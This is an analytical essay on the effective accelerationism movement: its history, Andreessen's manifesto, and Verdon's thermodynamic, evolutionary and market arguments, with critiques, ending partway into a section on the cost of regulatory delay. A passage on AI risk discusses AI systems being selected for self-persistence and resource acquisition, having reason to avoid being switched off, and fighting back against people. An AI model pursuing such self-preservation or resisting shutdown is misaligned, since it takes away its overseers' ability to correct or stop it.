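# Effective accelerationism: its claims, its strongest argument and the comparison with nuclear power

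## What effective accelerationism is and where it came from

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that began among technology workers on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents hold that technology, and artificial intelligence above all, should advance as fast as possible, and that attempts to slow or steer it from above mostly do harm. Fortune (2023) summarised their position as saying that pushing technology forward at nearly any cost is the only ethically justifiable course. The movement has no organisation, but it has a few short founding texts and the support of some well-known Silicon Valley investors.

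Most of effective accelerationism's disputes are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. AI alignment is the research problem of getting such systems to pursue the aims people intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many AI researchers think an AGI with the wrong aims would pose one. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories include Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

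The movement takes half its name from effective altruism (EA), a community whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Part of that community came to regard catastrophe from AI as one of the most important problems in the world. The founders of e/acc chose their name as a jab at EA, and at this part of it in particular. They call people who want AI slowed "decels" (short for decelerationists) and people who expect catastrophe from it "doomers".

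### From Twitter to Forbes

In the early months of the Covid pandemic, a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users began holding late-night conversations on Spaces, the site's audio chat rooms. The writer Nadia Asparouhova traced effective accelerationism to these conversations in *Tech Strikes Back*, an early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis. Many of the participants worked for large technology companies, found the work unambitious, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble with their employers. One of them went by Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. He later said he had wanted to make "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

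In May 2022 four Twitter users, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter that is the earliest known text about the movement. Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter the same month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", written largely to amuse or provoke. Other users responded with approval, criticism and puzzlement. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the group "absolutely bonkers".

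Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. It is a list of points, which they described as quickly assembled, that starts with the thermodynamics of living things and ends with economic policy. They credit "the original post by Swarthy", another pseudonymous writer. They oppose regulation because they think officials work from models far too simple for the economy they try to control, and because "over-regulating technologies suppresses variance", meaning that it reduces the variety of experiments from which better technologies emerge. They would let the free market find uses for new technologies.

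A useful definition of "over-regulating" would be imposing rules that prevent more good than harm, and hardly anyone is in favour of that. The dispute is about which rules do so. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives no test for deciding this and no example of a rule that passes or fails.

For some months this remained a conversation among a few accounts. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they would not, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In Asparouhova's account, effective accelerationists were reacting to this turn.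 Engineers had advocated earlier waves of technology while outsiders raised doubts, but now prominent engineers were raising doubts themselves. Many people who took up the label did not work on AI, so she does not think the debate over AI safety explains the movement's sudden popularity. She thinks it mattered more that e/acc pushed back against widespread public concern about the technology industry as a whole.

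In 2023, people with money and large audiences also began using the label. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their profiles. On 16 October 2023, Andreessen published a long essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

Six weeks later, Forbes revealed in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (2023) that Jezos, the movement's most prominent member, was Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist and former Google quantum computing engineer who had founded the AI hardware start-up Extropic in 2022. The magazine's reporters had matched details that Jezos gave about himself to public facts about Verdon. They also cited a forensic comparison of voice recordings, according to which the speaker in one Jezos recording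 was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Verdon had not wanted the exposure, but he posted a photograph under his real name the next day, and later that month he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast as the movement's creator.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The best-known text associated with e/acc, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), never uses the movement's name. In it, Andreessen calls himself a Techno-Optimist and endorses "accelerationism", which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The direct link to e/acc is in a closing list of 56 "patron saints", which includes @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord alongside Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) called the manifesto effective-accelerationist the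 day after it appeared. A later 404 Media article, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, treats the manifesto as the formal version of a position that accounts like @BasedBeffJezos had already spread.

The essay is written as a creed of about 5,200 words, in which the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe". Andreessen lists the patron saints "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", so readers have to find most of the evidence themselves.

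Andreessen bases his argument for technology on economic growth. He writes that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because developed societies are losing population and natural resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. This largely agrees with standard growth theory, which also traces lasting gains in income per person to productivity. He then makes two much larger claims, that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. In support, he lists past successes, such as the Green Revolution against starvation and vaccines against pandemics. These successes don't establish that every problem has a technical solution, or that a solution will arrive in time to prevent the damage.

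On markets, Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices carry that knowledge and people seeking profit act on it, which is why Andreessen calls the market economy "a discovery machine". He opposes a universal basic income and expects technology to raise wages and create work without limit. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to society. If that is even roughly right, the public loses far more than the company does when a rule blocks a useful product.

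The manifesto mainly attacks ideas. Andreessen describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He does not say what is wrong with each of these, or respond to the reasons for worrying that AI could cause extinction. The word "regulation" does not occur in the manifesto, although readers commonly take it for an attack on regulation. The closest he comes is "regulatory capture", when a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees. He lists it among his enemies, along with monopolies and cartels.

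Andreessen regards AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. From this he draws the essay's harshest claim, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing the AI that would have saved those lives "is a form of murder". The first part is a factual claim about what people lose when a technology arrives later than it could have. It is plausible for any technology that does save lives, but it is hard to say how many lives and how soon. The second part is a moral claim, and a weak one as it stands, because murder ordinarily means intentional killing, and a regulator who delays a product in the hope of preventing harm does not intend to kill anyone. Andreessen also counts only the deaths that delay would cause, and makes no allowance for the lives that slowing down would save if hasty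 development killed people too.

Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. He wants everyone in the world to reach the energy consumption of rich countries, and then wants to multiply the total a thousandfold. He calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for nearly unlimited energy without emissions. He says President Nixon was right to call in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but that bad ideas led to the technology being "effectively outlawed". He mainly blames the Precautionary Principle, which in its usual form holds that regulators may act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. He asserts that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls the outcome "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He offers no evidence that this was their motive or that the principle had this effect. Nuclear power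 is still a good example to choose, because his claims can be checked against decades of records on construction costs, accidents and rules.

The essay says that Techno-Optimism is not a political philosophy and that its adherents are not Utopians. Meyer rejected both disclaimers. He is surely right about the first, since condemning central planning and basic income and calling for a militarily strong America are political positions. The second is more a matter of degree. Andreessen says he expects change only at the margin, but he also foresees physical goods as cheap as pencils. He also foresees a population of 50 billion or more that goes on to settle other planets, a passage that Jones (2023) highlighted in a news report for Fortune.

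### Who belongs to it

People join e/acc by adding the label to their social media profiles. Studio Dirt, a culture publication, noted that the movement calls itself leaderless, although Jezos, with some 67,000 followers at the time, was its most recognisable figure. He calls it a "meta philosophy". Asparouhova found no agenda in it and described it as a reflection of a wider change of mood among people who build things. An informal Twitter poll of adherents split about evenly between left and right, but anyone could vote, so it shows little about the movement as a whole.

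People who use the label don't have to accept any particular doctrine, and the two main texts differ even on the place of human beings. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and some of the founders call themselves post-humanists. Andreessen insists that "all the machines work for us" and that people will always be technology's masters. Jezos and bayeslord are also milder on AI safety than their reputation suggests. Both have said repeatedly that they support work on alignment and object only to letting fear guide innovation. Someone with "e/acc" in a profile may hold any of these views, or may just enjoy the company of others who use the label. Claims therefore have to be attributed to particular writers, because refuting the physics arguments of 2022 would not refute Andreessen's economic ones.

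The looseness has also drawn criticism. Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both put a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses, and that either label lets people pose as deep-thinking do-gooders. That may well be true of many who adopted it, but this criticism concerns their motives, and the claims in the texts could be correct even if all their admirers were insincere.

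### Other accelerationisms, and ordinary optimism

The term "accelerationism" is older than e/acc, and several groups with little in common have used it. The most important for e/acc is the circle around Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and was a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there. Land treats capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and breaks up existing orders as it intensifies. In his account, human welfare is not the purpose of this process, and humanity may not survive it. He later became a leading writer of the neoreactionary movement, which rejects liberal democracy.

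Jezos and bayeslord openly acknowledge that Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him to describe technology and markets working together. All three disagree with Land about whether the process is good for anyone. The founders of e/acc want it to spread conscious life and civilisation, and Andreessen says the machine may be the most pro-human thing there is. He bases this on the record of falling prices, rising wages and better living standards. That impressive record comes from a period when machines still needed people to run them, while Land's darker forecast concerns what happens when they no longer do.

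Left accelerationists drew different conclusions from similar material. In a 2013 manifesto and a later book, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed keeping the technology that capitalism had produced, automating as much work as possible and using the results to build an economy beyond capitalism. Like e/acc's writers, they were impatient with nostalgia, but they rejected e/acc's faith in markets. The violent far right uses the word "accelerationism" for a strategy of terrorism that aims to hasten the collapse of society. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 wrote of accelerationism in this sense. E/acc's writers do not share this aim, since they want the existing civilisation to grow.

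The line between e/acc and ordinary techno-optimism is harder to draw. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith separates the belief that much useful technology remains to be discovered from the belief that new technology will make the world better. His views overlapped a good deal with Andreessen's manifesto, but he restated techno-optimism in his own terms. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 per cent of the manifesto's statements but objected to its accelerationism on existential risk from AI. Someone can hold both of the beliefs Smith describes and still think that some technologies need rules, or that the order in which they arrive matters. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that the order matters when he proposed d/acc, which would speed up technology but favour the kinds that defend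 people and spread power.

Progress studies is another related movement. It grew from a 2019 article in The Atlantic in which the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for a new science of progress. Its members work on particular obstacles to housing, clean energy and scientific research. They agree with e/acc that societies lose a great deal when they obstruct useful technology. But e/acc draws a more general conclusion, that acceleration is right as a rule, and is willing to apply that rule to AGI, where the possible harm is greatest.

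Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what the movement's writers claim about physics, markets and AI risk, and on how strong the argument about forfeited benefits is when made carefully. It also depends on whether regulation stopped the reactors, what was lost without them, and whether AI resembles nuclear power closely enough for the lesson to apply. Whether a claim is true, whether its advocates argue for it well and who profits if people believe it are separate questions, and for e/acc the answers could easily differ. The movement therefore deserves a serious answer even though it began partly as a joke and counts AI investors and a hardware founder among its leading voices.

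## What the movement claims about physics, markets and AI risk

The founders of effective accelerationism present it as a consequence of physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they start from the way matter organises itself into living things, treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as later cases of the same process, and conclude that people should help the process along. Guillaume Verdon, who co-wrote the notes as Beff Jezos, still argues this way. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu released in July 2026, he complained that his opponents argue in words alone, which makes bad assumptions easy to hide, and said he starts from the laws of physics.

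The steps of this argument need separate checks because they are different kinds of claim. The argument starts from an established theorem, continues with guesses about how far the theorem applies, and ends with a judgement about what is good.

### From a theorem to the "will of the universe"

The notes invoke a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". The part that matters here is a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine a single molecule in water at temperature T, and a machine that pulls the molecule from one state into another. Water jostles the molecule at random, so the work W that the pull takes is a little different every time. Crooks worked out how the results compare with those of the same pull done in reverse:

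P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

Here P_F(W) is the probability that the forward pull takes an amount of work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse pull gives the same amount back. ΔF is the difference between the two states in free energy, which is the energy available to do useful work. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy. W − ΔF is the wasted work. The odds of a process running backwards fall exponentially as the energy it wastes increases.

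If a pull wastes 10 kT, which is a tiny amount of energy, the forward result is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. A 170-gram billiard ball that starts at one metre per second and rolls to a stop wastes about 2 × 10^19 kT, which is why nobody has seen a resting ball draw heat from the cloth and roll back to the cue. Experimenters have confirmed the theorem by unfolding and refolding single molecules of RNA, so this step is solid physics, but it isn't specific to living things.

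The connection comes from Jeremy England, the physicist the notes cite. A system that absorbs energy from outside can use it to get over a barrier into a new arrangement. If it then loses that energy as heat, it can't easily get back. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy may therefore settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it, and these can look designed for the purpose. England called this dissipative adaptation.

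*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through England's derivation and finds no fault with it. England compared two possible end states of a system and asked which is likelier. The answer depends on the internal energy of each state, how easily each could revert to the starting point, how much work the system dissipates on the way there, and how much that amount varies from one path to another. All else being equal, the state reached with more dissipation is likelier.

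Jezos and bayeslord drop the condition and write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy. Without the condition, the claim is conjecture. Everything else is rarely equal, because the other terms contain all the chemistry of the system, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet. Mercury is smaller than Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it absorbs and radiates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. On Earth, too, most sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare soil.

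England has been more careful than his admirers. A comment under the LessWrong essay quotes a 2015 paper in which he warned that driving a system with energy sometimes produces "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He added that dissipation need not keep increasing over time. Near equilibrium, his theory even agrees with an older principle that systems settle into the state where they produce the least entropy.

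Extending the idea to the whole universe is the weakest part of the physics. England's derivation covers systems that have an outside source of energy and surroundings at a steady temperature. The Earth has both, but as far as anyone knows the universe has nothing outside it to supply energy. It is also strange to credit civilisations with producing entropy. Leaving aside the cosmic horizon, black holes hold nearly all the entropy in the observable universe, so the best way for people to maximise it would be to add their planet's matter to one. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes a civilisation that uses the entire energy output of the Milky Way and once prevents two black holes, each of three solar masses, from merging. It estimates that the civilisation would need over three trillion years to produce as much entropy as the merger would have. The usual formula for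 black holes gives a few hundred billion years, which doesn't change the conclusion.

This leaves the more modest idea that a flow of energy helps matter organise itself in some places and under some conditions. One commenter defended England's theory in this local form, and it may well explain something about the origin of life. But it doesn't predict that civilisations will grow larger or smarter, and it has no bearing on how fast technology ought to change. England seems never to have commented on the movement's use of his work. When he has spoken publicly about what his science means for how to live, as in the 18Forty podcast episode *Dr. Jeremy England*, he has talked about Judaism.

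According to the notes, e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". Even if the universe favoured ever greater civilisations, that would be a fact about what tends to happen, and treating it as a reason for action would require a further premise. A reader made this objection under the original post with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. High infant mortality was also natural for most of human history, and few people regard that as an argument against paediatrics.

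By 2026 Verdon had made the missing premise more explicit. He said that many effective altruists want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, whereas he would rather maximise the free energy that civilisation captures to sustain itself and grow. He measures this on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, and thinks pursuing pleasure for its own sake leads to slot machines and drugs. This version largely avoids the objection about black holes, because a black hole doesn't use energy to sustain anyone.

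Verdon has a point about the slot machines, and philosophers have long made it against simple forms of hedonism. But his alternative is still a value judgement. He prefers energy because physicists can measure it objectively, and he doubts that suffering is objective in that sense. Many measurable things don't matter, though, and somebody has to decide that energy does. The measure also gives odd results. If two civilisations were alike except that one used twice the energy and everyone in it was miserable, the miserable one would rank higher.

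### Why fight for the inevitable?

Verdon told Hsu that progress is "inevitable" and that people don't have the power to stop it. Later in the same conversation he called the effort to prevent over-regulation of AI "an active fight" and said that without it the outcomes would have been pretty bad. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if thermodynamics guaranteed acceleration, there would be no need for a movement to promote it.

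The best reply is that the physics describes which civilisations survive and does not prescribe anything. Verdon's slogan for this is "accelerate or die". On this reading, progress will continue somewhere, and each person, company or country can choose whether to take part, but those who refuse will lose ground to those who don't. Hsu illustrated the idea with a world divided into two regions, one that slows AI down and one that "lets it rip", and he and Verdon both expected the second to dominate. The advice that follows is conditional: people who want the things they care about to last should pursue growth. This reasoning is valid and doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because it starts from something people already want. History gives it some support, since countries that industrialised early came to dominate many that did not.

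However, selection favours survival, and speed only sometimes helps a civilisation survive. A hasty experiment can destroy a civilisation, just as stagnation can. Evolution can continue after such losses because it works on large populations, whereas people now live in one closely connected civilisation, with no other to replace it.

What survives also matters. Verdon acknowledged a trade-off in the interview. Something that never changes becomes less and less suited to its surroundings, but something that changes very fast soon has little in common with what it used to be. If the winners of the race are machines that share nothing with the people who built them, the machines' survival does nothing for a mother who wants her grandchildren to flourish. The conditional advice gives her a reason to accelerate only if acceleration preserves what she values, and people disagree about whether accelerating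 AI would do that.

### Variance and Fisher's theorem

The notes use evolution to connect physics to economics. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it keeps directing resources towards the groups most useful to civilisation. This process needs variance, and the notes support the claim with a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the rate of change in average fitness is proportional to the variance in fitness. Verdon summarised this in 2026 as "the more you F around, the more you find out".

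Fisher's theorem is narrower than this. Under the theorem, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, provided the environment stays fixed. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes added together, which parents pass on reliably. It excludes differences due to luck or to rare combinations of genes. Fisher expected worsening conditions, including better competitors, to cancel much of the gain, so the theorem doesn't imply that a population will actually become fitter.

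Suppose half the bacteria in a dish multiply at 1 per cent an hour and the other half at 3 per cent. The average growth rate is 2 per cent and the variance (0.01 squared) is 0.0001, so by the theorem, selection initially raises the average by 0.01 percentage points every hour. The average rises only because the fast bacteria crowd out the slow ones. Once the slow ones are gone, the variance is zero and the average stops rising.

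This supports part of what the movement wants. If nobody knows which idea is best, it helps to try many and let the bad ones fail. Verdon cites the start-ups of San Francisco and his own attempt to redesign the computer chip as examples. The analogy with genes is loose, since a company that succeeded by luck has nothing useful to pass on, but the case for experimenting doesn't depend on it. The notes also include a suggestion for an archipelago of small "network states" with different systems of government, which would compete for members and money. In each case the failures are small and separate. When a start-up goes bankrupt, its investors lose money but the other start-ups keep running.

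The argument doesn't hold when one failure could end the whole process. A bet that doubles your money 99 times in 100 and otherwise takes all of it has a very high average return. It still makes sense to stake everything on it only a few times, because the chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 37 per cent and of surviving 500 is less than 1 per cent. Fisher's theorem doesn't apply to a choice like this, because it describes change at one moment in a population that continues to exist.

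Verdon says that species maintain genetic variance to hedge their bets. That's true, but it shows what is wrong with the broader claim. Some desert plants produce seeds that germinate in different years, so a single drought can't kill them all. Variation among the seeds lowers the risk to the species. It is therefore consistent to favor variety among separate experiments and be very cautious about any experiment that puts everyone at risk together, as many people who fear AGI do.

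Hsu raised a version of this objection on Manifold. He suggested that the doomers would accept as much variance as possible if they could minimize the chance of a disaster for humanity. Verdon answered that they can't minimize that chance and keep the variance. Breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable, and in his view suppressing the extremes suppresses breakthroughs too, leaving a rigid society that cracks when conditions change.

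Whether Verdon is right depends on whether the same experiments produce the breakthroughs and the disasters. Often they don't, as when biologists confine dangerous viruses to sealed laboratories and still discover drugs elsewhere. The two are harder to separate in general-purpose AI, because a system that can design medicines can probably design poisons too. This makes his worry that restrictions would prevent breakthroughs more plausible, but it also makes the systems more dangerous. He adds that standing still also risks extinction, since a stagnant civilisation might be unable to deflect an asteroid. That is a reason to compare the dangers of delay with the dangers of speed, as the next section does, but it doesn't show that speed is safer.

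### What regulators can know

The notes describe officials' simple models as "low-order", meaning that they include the direct effects of a rule and perhaps the first reactions to it. According to the notes, officials also see only part of what is happening, and information decays as it passes up a hierarchy. The notes claim that even a state that could see everything would fail, because its officials would still need models simple enough for people to understand. They add that anyone who corrupts the top of the hierarchy gains control of the rest.

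Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, which Andreessen borrows, comes from a 1945 essay, "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Much of the knowledge he had in mind is local and temporary, such as which machine is idle or which supplier has a surplus. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why the price rose. The argument applies well to AI, because no agency could have predicted all the uses people have found for chatbots, and one that had to approve each use beforehand would have prevented many good ones.

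But Hayek was arguing against central planning, and he didn't think his argument ruled out regulation. In *The Road to Serfdom*, published the year before, he accepted that a state could ban certain poisons, require special precautions in their use and limit working hours without damaging competition. He also recognised that prices fail to reflect some harms, such as a factory's smoke. Prices carry information about a cost only if someone has to pay it. A company that takes a small risk of a worldwide catastrophe doesn't pay for the risk, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could collect damages. Hayek's reasoning is therefore a strong objection to officials choosing which AI products people may have, but a much weaker one to a rule against building something that could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

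The claim about chaos goes beyond Hayek, and it would rule out even sensible regulation. People can't predict the weather a year ahead, but they can require roofs to withstand storms. Governments could ban lead in petrol without a model of the entire economy, because they only needed to know that lead poisons children. And if society is too chaotic for anyone to foresee the effects of a rule, it's also too chaotic for Jezos and bayeslord to foresee that acceleration will turn out well.

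O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, regard the movement's faith in markets as more worrying than its faith in technology. They argue that competition and the pursuit of profit and speed give AI developers the wrong incentives for safety, and that an economy which pursues endless growth will tend to produce AI that does the same. They belong to the post-growth school, which opposes growth in GDP as a goal for rich countries, and readers who reject that view will not accept their whole argument. Their complaint that e/acc would run 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system is more of a jibe than an objection, since old institutions can be good. But their point about incentives holds without either the post-growth view or that complaint, since a laboratory that spends six months on extra tests may lose its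 customers to one that doesn't.

In 2026 Verdon said that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argued that since little information reaches the top, only a few simple instructions should come back down, much as the US Federal Reserve affects the whole economy by setting one interest rate. He could imagine some regulation of AI on this model, but thinks "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works. That conclusion doesn't follow, because ignorance about a technology is as much a reason to distrust assurances that it's safe as to distrust detailed rules.

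Verdon's worry about corruption is harder to dismiss. He told Hsu that power attracts people who want it for themselves, and that a leader's good intentions don't protect against whoever takes over next. He thinks Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is probably a good person but could lose control of a very powerful tool to somebody worse. The same worry applies to both governments and companies. Verdon trusts companies more because badly run ones go out of business, while badly run governments persist. But companies go out of business when they lose money, and a company can be very profitable while it endangers others.

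### How likely is a catastrophe?

The notes contain no estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and little direct argument that it won't. Verdon went further in the interview, saying that doomers imagine AI systems as greedy, suspicious humans, shaped by evolution to look out for threats. He said the systems of 2026 have "little to no interest in self-persistence" and that they start up, read some notes about what they were doing, work for a while and shut down.

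He also believes that fear of AI helps cause what people fear. He calls this hyperstition, a term from Nick Land's circle for an idea that makes itself true. His examples are researchers who study how viruses could become more dangerous and then let one escape, and AI companies that train their models in hacking because they worry about hacking. He adds that if some people try to destroy AI systems, the systems may acquire a reason to fight back.

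This argument has some merit. Research into dangers can create new ones, and several AI companies founded to make AI safe ended up speeding its development. But that is a reason to choose research projects carefully, not to think the danger is small. Flying has become very safe partly because aircraft engineers spend their careers imagining crashes.

The main objection comes from Verdon's own theory. He told Hsu that complexity grows as a result of "every system trying to maximize its persistence", and he wants AI systems to compete freely in a changing environment. If he's right about selection, the AI systems that spread will be those best at keeping themselves running and acquiring resources. Researchers in AI safety reach a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. A system with almost any long-term aim has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the aim once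 it's off. Verdon accepts that future systems might come to value their own persistence, so even if the machines he describes are harmless now, they may not stay that way.

AI researchers are divided. In a 2023 survey cited by O'Neill and colleagues, about two thirds of the computer scientists questioned thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 38 per cent put the chance of something as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Such surveys measure opinion, and nobody has a track record of forecasting an event like this. The results suggest that someone can be optimistic about AI on balance and still consider the risk far too high to ignore.

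### Many competing systems or a few controlled ones

Verdon's main fear is that one company or government will have much better AI than everyone else. It could then predict what others would do, manipulate them and stay in power indefinitely. When Hsu asked him to describe his nightmare, he said it was a world government that persuades people they aren't responsible enough to use AI, keeps the only powerful system for itself and turns democracy into an illusion. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," he said. In Hsu's explanation of this scenario, slowing AI down works only if nobody is exempt, because otherwise a place like Singapore could carry on and win. Somebody would therefore need power over all the world's computing, and could use it to dominate everyone else.

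Verdon's remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible. He supports open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and wants everyone to own a personal AI. He suggests a right to computing power, similar to the right to bear arms in the US Second Amendment. If an attacker uses AI to break into a network or design a disease, defenders with AI of similar quality can respond. He rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons because he thinks intelligence, unlike those weapons, can repair as well as destroy.

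Many of his opponents share the fear of concentrated power, including Vitalik Buterin, whose d/acc aims to prevent it by favouring defensive technology. But they question whether wide distribution is enough. It works if defence is at least as easy as attack. That may be true in computer security, where a defender can find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It's doubtful for engineered diseases, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. When attack is easier, the risk depends on how many groups are able to attack. If 1,000 groups each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of releasing something catastrophic, and their chances are independent, the risk for the year is about 63 per cent. With ten such groups it's about 1 per cent.

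A balance of power among AI systems also wouldn't necessarily protect people. European states kept one another in check for centuries, but this did little to protect the people they colonised. If AI systems become far more capable than humans, a stable balance between them might leave humans similarly unprotected.

Verdon wants power over AI to remain dispersed, but he opposes nearly all regulation, and an unregulated market won't necessarily disperse it. The most advanced models cost enormous sums to train, which favours a few rich companies. Breaking up those companies or forcing them to share their technology would take a strong government. Verdon relies on open-source developers and rival laboratories to catch up, and they may do so, but competition also gives the leaders a strong incentive to stay ahead. He is nevertheless right that a body powerful enough to stop AI development everywhere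 would be dangerous. Anyone who proposes a worldwide halt has to explain who would enforce it and what would restrain the enforcers.

### Successors to humanity

The movement's most unusual claim is that intelligence need not remain biological or human. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord argue that minds will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars, where most of the free energy is. They compare the wish to keep humans at the centre with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that if every species among our ancestors had feared what might branch off from it, humans would never have existed.

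Verdon's account in 2026 was gentler. He expects several kinds of future to exist side by side. Some people might stay as they are, others might alter their genes or merge with machines, and some intelligences would be entirely artificial. "Anything that can happen will happen," he said. He said he wants to avoid a war between people and AI, and he hopes that the two will live in symbiosis and that AI will help extend human lives. He would upload his mind to a computer if he could, although he feels no need to live for ever.

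If an artificial mind could enjoy things and suffer, it would be hard to justify ignoring it because it ran on silicon. But the movement's conclusion depends on such minds being conscious, and the notes offer no evidence that they would be. The notes suggest that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence reaches a certain scale. They also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would act cleverly without experiencing anything, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. Nobody knows whether either claim is true. Consciousness may have helped animals to think, but engineers often achieve the same result in a different way, as with aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings. If the claim about zombies is wrong, a civilisation could spread across the galaxy and score very highly on the Kardashev scale without containing anyone able to experience it.

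The comparison with astronomy doesn't help either, because Galileo's opponents were wrong about a fact, and caring especially about human beings isn't a factual mistake. The argument from ancestry has a similar problem, because it depends on judging evolution only from the descendants' point of view. Neanderthals shared ancestors with modern humans and died out after modern humans reached Europe, and what followed would have been little comfort to them.

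Few people would call a succession a catastrophe if humans chose over many generations to alter themselves or to leave the world to artificial heirs they admired, but nearly all would if a machine killed everyone next year, even if it then built a great civilisation. Verdon clearly prefers the peaceful version. Yet his measure of progress counts only the energy captured and the intelligence it sustains, so he cannot use it to explain why the violent version would be worse.

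## The strongest form of the argument that over-regulation forfeits benefits

The case for acceleration is stronger without thermodynamics. Most new technologies have done far more good than harm, and when one arrives late, people lose lives and wealth that they never get back. Regulators take the blame for visible harms but not for benefits that never appear, so they tend to be too strict, and their rules tighten more easily than they loosen. The risks of AI are too small to outweigh these losses, or regulation would reduce the risks too little, so governments that slow AI down will do more harm than good.

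A person can accept every step of this argument and still think that many regulations are good. The first four premises are about technology and government in general, and they justify some suspicion of new rules. The argument depends on the fifth premise, which is about AI in particular, much more than e/acc's writers usually acknowledge.

### The record of technology and the cost of delay

Global life expectancy at birth has risen from a little over 30 years in 1900 to about 73 today. Two centuries ago, around four in ten children died before they were five, compared with about one in 27 now. Vaccines, clean water, fertiliser and antibiotics caused much of this improvement, and it's hard to think of any harm from technology on the same scale.

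But an average is a poor guide to an unusual case. People would have been better off if nobody had ever put lead in petrol or asbestos in schools. The record also doesn't show how technologies would have turned out without any rules, because it includes the effects of regulation. Cars, for example, became safer partly because governments required seat belts and crash tests. And the record can't include a technology that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to compile it, so it is weak evidence about extinction even though it is strong evidence about ordinary harms.

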